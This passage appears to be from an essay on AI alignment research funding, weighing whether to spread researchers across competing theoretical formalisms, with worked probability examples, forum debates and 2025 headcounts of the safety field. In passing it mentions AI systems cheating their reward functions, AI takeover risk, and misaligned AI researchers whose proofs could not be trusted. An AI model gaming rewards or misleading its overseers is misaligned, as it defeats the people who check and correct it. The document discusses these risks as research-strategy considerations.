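The model of a central funder fits alignment theory fairly well, because a handful of funds have paid for much of the work outside universities. A few of their decisions can therefore matter more than the competition for credit that Kitcher models. But these funders often choose people more than projects, as Hubinger did when he argued for a kind of tenure. Avin says that his results do not extend to such funders, because his model assumes that all scientists are equally able and only the project matters. In a small field, one exceptional theorist may matter more than a promising project.

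Alignment theorists also lack the shared measure of success that the models rely on. In Kitcher's model, approaches succeed or fail; in O'Connor's, laboratories accumulate credit; and in Avin's, a finished project has a definite height on a landscape. Open Philanthropy's expert readers could not agree on the value of even a finished piece of work, logical induction. Reviewers who disagree about familiar work are a weaker guide than the simulated ones, which strengthens the case against relying on them alone. A lottery would also work less well, because a lucky find helps other researchers only if they recognise it.

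The chances of success are also unknown. In the example with ten theorists, the best split is nine on the first formalism and one on the second if the second's chance of success can never exceed 5 per cent, and five on each if its maximum is 50 per cent, the same as the first's. Estimates for real formalisms vary widely, as Dewey's disagreement with MIRI over HRAD showed. A funder can use the example to see how much the best split depends on such estimates, but not to obtain them. The example also assumes that the two formalisms succeed or fail independently.

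Hidden effort is less of a problem in a small field than Gross and Bergstrom suppose. A fund manager who knows an applicant's colleagues can find out whether the applicant worked honestly during a year without results, and can pay for the attempt. Demski offered his donors this kind of arrangement, but it favours people the funders already know.

The models also give long-term research time to produce results. Avin's runs simulated 50 years. In Sakamoto's simulations with no outsiders and equal shares, the best proportion of competitive funding was 60 to 80 per cent in the short run but 20 to 40 per cent in the long run. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years therefore has some reason to concentrate on approaches that already show results, provided that at least one of them could solve the problem.

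## Arguments for and against spreading bets across formalisms

To use the models, a funder has to judge whether competing formalisms are likely to fail together and how many people each one needs before it produces anything. Nobody has measured either for alignment theory. People argue about them indirectly, by disagreeing over what advanced AI will be like, how much time remains and whether intelligence is simple enough to have a theory.

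### Covering different assumptions

In 2017 Krakovna proposed that a line of research is worthwhile if it helps cover the range of reasonable assumptions about advanced AI. Researchers do not know how such systems will work, so she wanted teams to start from different assumptions in the hope that some would be right. She asked, for example, whether it is better to define a concept such as harm directly or to have a machine learn it from people, and whether safety is easier to ensure in a unified agent or in a system of separately trained parts. She thought MIRI's controversial research was quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

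Krakovna thought that work on harmful side effects needed more theory, including a formal account of what a side effect is. She thought that work on machines that cheat their reward functions was already abstract and needed more experiments instead.

Her argument is strongest when one formalism would work in exactly the cases where another fails. In the earlier example with ten theorists, the favourite formalism could succeed at most 50 per cent of the time and the long shot at most 20 per cent. Suppose these limits are the chances that each formalism's assumptions are true, and that each theorist has a 30 per cent chance of solving the problem if their formalism's assumptions are true. The example treated the two sets of assumptions as independent. The table adds two other cases and gives, for all three, the chance that at least one formalism succeeds.

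| Theorists on the favourite / long shot | Assumptions never true together | Independent | Long shot's true only if the favourite's are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 0 | 0.486 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| 9 / 1 | 0.540 | 0.511 | 0.482 |
| 8 / 2 | 0.573 | 0.525 | 0.477 |
| 7 / 3 | 0.590 | 0.530 | 0.470 |
| 6 / 4 | 0.593 | 0.526 | 0.459 |
| 5 / 5 | 0.582 | 0.513 | 0.444 |

If the two formalisms' assumptions are never true together, the field should put four theorists on the long shot, which raises its overall chance of success by almost 11 percentage points. If the long shot can work only where the favourite does, every theorist who moves to it lowers that chance, because the move makes no difference when both sets of assumptions are true and wastes the theorist's work when only the favourite's are true.

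A funder who follows Krakovna should therefore look for different assumptions, since formalisms with different mathematics can share the same ones. AIXI, DeepMind's theorems about world models and ARIA's safety certificates use three kinds of mathematics, but all treat the agent as separate from the world it acts in. If that simplification hides the main danger, they could all fail together. Dewey, by contrast, thought HRAD had its best chance if advanced AI did not resemble the machine learning of his day, which is when research on existing systems would be least useful. That puts HRAD closer to the first column of the table than to the last.

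The main weakness of Krakovna's criterion is that it depends heavily on the word "reasonable". Anyone can find an assumption that nobody else makes, and other researchers may have avoided it because it is wrong. If the long shot's assumptions had a 2 per cent chance of being true, it would not deserve even one of the ten theorists, however well it complemented the favourite. Covering more assumptions is a reason to fund unpopular work, but someone still has to estimate how likely each assumption is to be true.

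### Research is not a share portfolio

Advocates of diversification often compare research to investment, where a fund that puts everything into its most promising share loses everything if that share collapses. They also point out that for years, safety researchers put much of their effort into reinforcement learning, partly because it was the more general framework. The wider machine learning community meanwhile concentrated on deep learning, which turned out to be at least as important.

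One critic answered that the comparison with finance is mistaken. Investors diversify because they will accept a lower average return to reduce variance. Someone trying to prevent a catastrophe wants the largest expected reduction in risk and has no reason to give up any of it for a steadier outcome.

A simple calculation supports the critic. If two formalisms are equally promising and each theorist adds five percentage points to the chance that their chosen formalism succeeds, ten theorists working on one give it a 50 per cent chance. Putting five on each gives each formalism a 25 per cent chance, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 44 per cent, because sometimes both succeed and the extra success is wasted. Splitting helped in the earlier example only because of diminishing returns, as the tenth person on the favourite added so little.

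Returns to adding people can also increase at first, since it is hard to do research entirely alone. Suppose that fewer than six people working on a formalism achieve nothing. Any split of ten theorists then leaves at least one group too small to achieve anything. Putting seven on the favourite and three on the long shot gives a 46 per cent chance of success, down from 53 per cent without the threshold and below the 49 per cent for putting all ten on the favourite. With twelve theorists, putting six on each formalism gives a 54 per cent chance, compared with 49 per cent for putting all twelve on the favourite. A field with such a threshold should therefore concentrate on one formalism until it has enough people to staff two.

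Producing theorems evidently takes fewer than six people. Logical induction had five authors, and pairs of researchers developed much of infra-Bayesianism and the theory of natural latents. But the critic was concerned with preventing catastrophe, and suggested that alignment work might reduce the risk only once it is fully mature. Turning a formalism's first theorems into a method that engineers trust could take hundreds of people. If so, backing several formalisms might produce interesting research but no usable method, and the field would do better to choose the approach most likely to apply to the systems companies build.

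The critic still thought that, on balance, a varied portfolio was probably worthwhile because people would learn from it. A small group can often find out whether an idea merits a larger group. Timaeus began with such a trial, and its donors could have stopped funding it afterwards. This is a good argument for funding many small trials, though not for funding all of them indefinitely.

The ten theorists in the example are also interchangeable, unlike real ones. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2017), then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, suggested that the community discuss the ideal portfolio together, and that each person then ask where the field falls short of it and what they are comparatively good at. In his illustration, Hermione is better than Harry Potter and their friends at every task but can do only one, so the group gets the best overall result by dividing up the tasks. In the ten-theorist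 example, if those who move to the long shot are half as likely to solve the problem because they trained in something else, the most the field can gain by splitting falls from 4.4 percentage points to about 1.5. Recruiting people who already know another formalism is usually a more efficient way to diversify than persuading current researchers to change.

### Searching under the streetlight

Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that nobody had planned how work in the field was distributed. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where the light is better, rather than where he dropped them. His story of Alice and Bob illustrates how funders reward visible progress without knowing whether it matters.

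Wentworth added two causes that affect who does theory. He imagined the head of an AI company choosing between two safety advisers, one of whom thinks that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with a race to build powerful AI. The company adopts a version of the other adviser's views. Wentworth also blamed recruitment through effective altruist student clubs, which mostly attract ordinary science and engineering undergraduates. He thought these students know too little mathematics to start on the hardest problems. He wanted people with roughly the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, working in a community mostly separate from the existing field.

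Wentworth criticized researchers' choice of problems but did not object to borrowed mathematics. In the discussion of *The Field of AI Alignment*, he explained that people usually find a way into a hard problem by noticing an analogy with something they know and borrowing its tools. By his account, researchers who know a lot of existing mathematics are the most likely to leave easier problems for hard ones. His own theory of natural latents takes this approach, using tools from information theory.

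An early reply in the same discussion compared Wentworth's position to that of linguists and computer vision researchers who dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern matching that missed the essence of language. They thought progress on such systems was not progress towards intelligence, and they were largely wrong. Modest work on today's models might likewise lead to a solution, even if it does not look like one. Wentworth accepted that research need not attack the hardest problem directly and that most work in any field is poor, but objected that in alignment the worst work was also the most popular. He wanted results general enough to remain useful once the rest of the problem was solved, and thought most work on current models failed this test.

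The other participant answered that popularity had been a poor guide in mainstream AI too. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early large language model, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with scale. This helped defend the field against Wentworth, but it is also a good reason to spread bets, because if researchers often fail to recognise important work when it appears, funding only what they currently admire will miss some of it. Both agreed that interpretability might succeed, although Wentworth thought it would need about ten times as long as the field probably had.

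Others doubted that theorists could tell whether they were making progress. An experimenter soon finds out when an idea fails, but a theorist can produce elegant mathematics for years without learning whether it applies to anything. One commenter thought the mathematics of Wentworth's natural abstractions might be correct, but that advanced AI systems were very unlikely to rely on such concepts heavily enough for people to redirect the systems' goals. Another cited evidence that different models represent the world in similar ways, and considered Wentworth's approach the most promising of the theoretical ones. Experiments can therefore bear on at least part of his theory, though it is harder to say what experiment would count against logical induction.

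Wentworth's proposal also leaves funders with the problem of deciding whom to fund. A reader who agreed that important ideas can take years to become presentable pointed out that the delay makes this hard, and had no solution. Hubinger's informal tenure helps only researchers who have already proved themselves. Ngo, an AI researcher who has written widely about the field, thinks the field is limited more by a shortage of talent than of money, and that funders have great difficulty telling in advance who will do good research. If he is right, a funder that wants more formalisms needs to find more people able to judge them, not just increase its budget.

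New theorists may also have trouble entering the field. A physics doctoral student replied to the essay that they seemed to be the kind of person Wentworth wanted, and were willing to be an underpaid assistant while they learned. Their only lead was to apply to MATS, and they feared they would end up working on easy problems rather than important ones. This is one person's impression, and a reviewer of the essay said Wentworth was wrong about how technically qualified MATS participants are.

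According to one theorist in the same discussion, when MIRI in effect declared defeat, many people concluded that any approach resembling agent foundations was hopeless. A field that relies on one organisation for a whole line of research can lose that line when the organisation's leaders lose confidence. Funding the same formalism at two organisations may therefore protect it better than funding a second formalism at the same organisation.

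### Whether intelligence has a simple theory

Spreading bets to invented theory makes sense only if it has some chance of working. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay by an author sympathetic to alignment research, expressed scepticism about Paul Christiano's attempt to solve alignment with mathematical proofs. It argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through "dumb hacks and intuitions", and its author expected progress on aligning these systems to come the same way.

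Richard Ngo's *What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective on the field, revived the question. He accepts that developers have come much closer to building general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he considers the idea that they would do so both a prediction and a research strategy, and thinks the prediction's success does not show that the strategy was good.

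One commenter on his essay thought intelligence was probably so complicated that any theory of it like those in physics would need absurd simplifications. Someone replied that motion, life and computation might have seemed just as hopeless before Newton, Darwin and Turing. People find it hard to distinguish a subject that is really messy from one they do not yet understand. Someone else added that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to trying to find such a theory, while enormous effort had gone into improving deep learning.

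These examples show that simple theories are possible in unlikely places, but all of them are successes, and the reply conceded that some fields have stayed messy. The small number of attempts is a better argument for more funding. A few people failing to find a theory in 15 years is weak evidence about whether one exists, and better evidence about how long finding one might take.

The most telling testimony against funding agent foundations as alignment research came from a contributor to the field, who had come up with the main result behind Löbian cooperation, in which programs cooperate after proving theorems about each other's code. This person no longer saw much connection between agent foundations and the alignment of the AI systems that companies are developing. They called agent foundations "an extremely fun field of math/philosophy" and left others to decide whether it deserved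 money. Most people who vouch for a theory have an interest in its being important, so this admission carries some weight, but other theorists who know the subject equally well disagree.

The participants also argued about whether theory normally comes before or after engineering. One said that steam engines preceded thermodynamics by more than a century, so scientists had working machines to measure before they had a theory. Another objected that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's discoveries about heat. This participant accepted that thermodynamics also depended heavily on progress in engineering, and that Black was an experimenter who didn't work mainly with symbols. The example favours theorists who stay close to working systems, as those at Timaeus and Simplex do.

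One participant, who thought that events had vindicated work on existing models, listed the theories they found most promising: computational mechanics, singular learning theory, early work on games among many agents, and accounts of agency based on causal graphs. None was ready for use in real systems. Another participant, who disagreed with the first, liked all four but counted at least the last two as agent foundations and argued that none had come from working directly on language models. Since agent foundations had received far less attention and money, this person took the list as evidence in its favour.

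That conclusion is a little too strong. Researchers at Timaeus and Simplex have tested their theories on transformers, so work on real networks contributed to the first two theories. All four also adapt mathematics from established disciplines. The exchange therefore supports spreading bets across adapted formalisms more clearly than inventing new ones.

Participants in the discussion also disagreed about funding. One complained that reliance on a single major funder had badly distorted the field, while another thought the number of funders mattered less than the conflict between this funder's strong agenda and that of the field's founders. In the follow-up to *What just happened?*, Ngo says a partial paradigm change began around the time OpenAI was founded and Open Philanthropy became active in alignment. This timing is equally consistent with money causing the change and with researchers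 and funders responding to the same advances in deep learning.

### When time is short

In his 2017 talk, Cotton-Barratt sorted strategies by when transformative AI might arrive. If it was less than ten years away, researchers had no time to do a doctorate first. If it was 25 to 60 years away, they should build solid foundations and put getting them right ahead of speed. He argued that most projects should plan for one main scenario, while the community as a whole should cover several. On this view, the case for agent foundations weakens as people come to expect transformative AI sooner, because the long timeline it mainly plans for becomes less likely.

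A funder still has to consider how much difference it could make in each scenario. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that, if people kept control of AI, the future would be worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one. Reducing the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario, before considering how likely each scenario is.

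Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers who can start immediately meet this condition. Funders probably do not, because they would struggle to spend large sums effectively before 2027 and may be able to hire AI researchers later. So even with the same forecast, a theorist could reasonably leave foundational work for something more immediate while a funder continues to pay for it. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note, and the estimate depends on speculative judgements, such as how much influence authoritarian governments would have in each scenario.

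Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argued instead that if AI systems will soon be able to do research, people can hand them unfinished theories to complete. A theory that human researchers could not finish for decades may then be worth starting now, because without it people would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement about what to study. The argument applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, since interpretability is more likely to be useful in the short term anyway.

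One respondent to *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* guessed that short timelines would still make long-horizon research about a tenth as useful, and noted that it took time away from work on existing systems or on policy. If current theories are wrong, giving them to AI researchers might also entrench the mistakes. The same person suspected that theorists liked the argument because it justified what they were already doing. Another respondent said that the AI systems doing the work might be misaligned, which would leave people little reason to trust their proofs or choice of definitions.

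Nesov's argument depends on AI preserving a good deal of the value of foundational work when time is short. Suppose that a year of work on foundations is worth 30 units if there is plenty of time, and that a year of work on existing systems is worth 10 in any case. If foundations are worthless when time is short, they are the better choice only while the chance of short timelines is below 67 per cent. If AI can finish the work and it keeps a tenth of its value, that threshold rises only to 74 per cent. If it keeps a third of its value, foundations are never the worse choice. Nobody has good evidence for any of these numbers.

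The respondents also disagreed about who would direct the AI researchers. One thought that leading companies would decide which research received computing power, so theorists should work harder to make their agendas credible to those companies. Another answered that several companies compete and sell access to their models, so independent theorists could use nearly the best systems without anyone's approval. A third thought companies might stop selling access to their most capable models, for example because of the risk of cyberattacks. If companies choose, an invented formalism with few supporters would be at the greatest disadvantage, because those supporters would again have to convince people who do not know the subject.

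*You should delay engineering heavy research* starts from the same expectation of faster research and recommends waiting. A space probe launched towards Alpha Centauri in 2025 would probably arrive after one launched in 2040 with better engines. Likewise, researchers should not begin a large project now unless its value depends on its timing. The advice is about engineering, and following it would leave more time for theory. But if AI also makes proofs much easier to produce, theorists should put off the longest proofs for the same reason.

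One respondent to Nesov suggested that if AIs that can do research arrive soon and many can work in parallel, the most useful things to prepare for now are ways to check whether an approach is sound and evidence about whether it could eventually work. With both, a field might be able to pursue many formalisms at once. Resolution's agent foundations team is partly a bet that AI can speed up this kind of theory. If it can, the theorists' work would shift from proving theorems to choosing definitions and deciding which results matter, the part that outside reviewers of MIRI's papers found hardest to judge.

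### How the field is spread today

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that organisations working on technical AI safety had the equivalent of 620 full-time staff in September 2025. The *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* posted on another forum gives 604. The author found organisations with the help of an AI search tool, then visited their websites to estimate how many people worked at each. Adding up the entries for active organisations gives these approximate totals for the largest categories and the most theoretical ones:

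| Category | Full-time equivalents | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous technical research | 210 | Google DeepMind, MATS |
| Interpretability | 122 | Anthropic, Timaeus, Simplex |
| Evaluations | 100 | UK AI Security Institute, METR |
| Language model safety | 82 | OpenAI |
| Reinforcement learning safety | 29 | CHAI |
| Agent foundations | 8 | Dovetail, Kosoy's group, Orthogonal |
| Other theory | 4 | Alignment Research Center |

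Agent foundations thus has just over 1 per cent of the total. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because the list omits independent theorists such as Wentworth and Demski. It also counts MIRI's ten technical researchers as gone in 2024, although the agent foundations team left to continue its work independently. But adding ten more people would bring the share to only about 3 per cent.

The categories group researchers by subject rather than by the mathematics they use, so they are a poor guide to how many people work on adapted formalisms. Timaeus and Simplex are counted under interpretability, CHAI under reinforcement learning safety, and the DeepMind researchers who use causal influence diagrams in a miscellaneous total. Even if all 20 people at Timaeus, Simplex and CHAI worked on formalisms, they and the 12 people in the two theoretical categories would make up about 5 per cent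 of the field.

The total is also uncertain. An academic objected that the count leaves out people who work on safety at organisations that don't describe themselves that way, including research institutes in China. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* uses a different definition, technical work intended to prevent future AI systems from having large unintended negative effects on the world. It lists more than 500 full-time equivalents for one activity alone, adjusting models by optimising their output, which most large AI companies do as part of ordinary product development. Including them all would nearly double the field and reduce theory's share accordingly.

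Arb Research also estimates that 10 to 50 people work on unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model. This one technique may therefore employ several times as many people as all the agent foundations groups in the other count, though the two estimates come from different methods. Arb Research spent only about two hours on each entry and admits that its review mostly captures work on problems clear enough to write a paper about, so it probably misses some of the early theory that Wentworth wants people to do.

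Funding is harder to break down by agenda than headcount, because many grants support whole organisations. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, theorists and agent foundations groups received about 5 per cent of the money, which is larger than their share of people in the field. However, the fund has supported these groups more than most funders have, and its grants also cover policy and advocacy.

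According to the growth analysis, the number of technical staff is rising by 21 per cent a year. A field that doubles in under four years can support more separate groups than it could in 2017, even if each needs a minimum number of people to achieve anything. Little of this growth has reached agent foundations, where, according to the count, Dovetail has five people, Kosoy's group two and Orthogonal one. If a formalism needed six people to make progress, none of the three groups would be large enough on its own.
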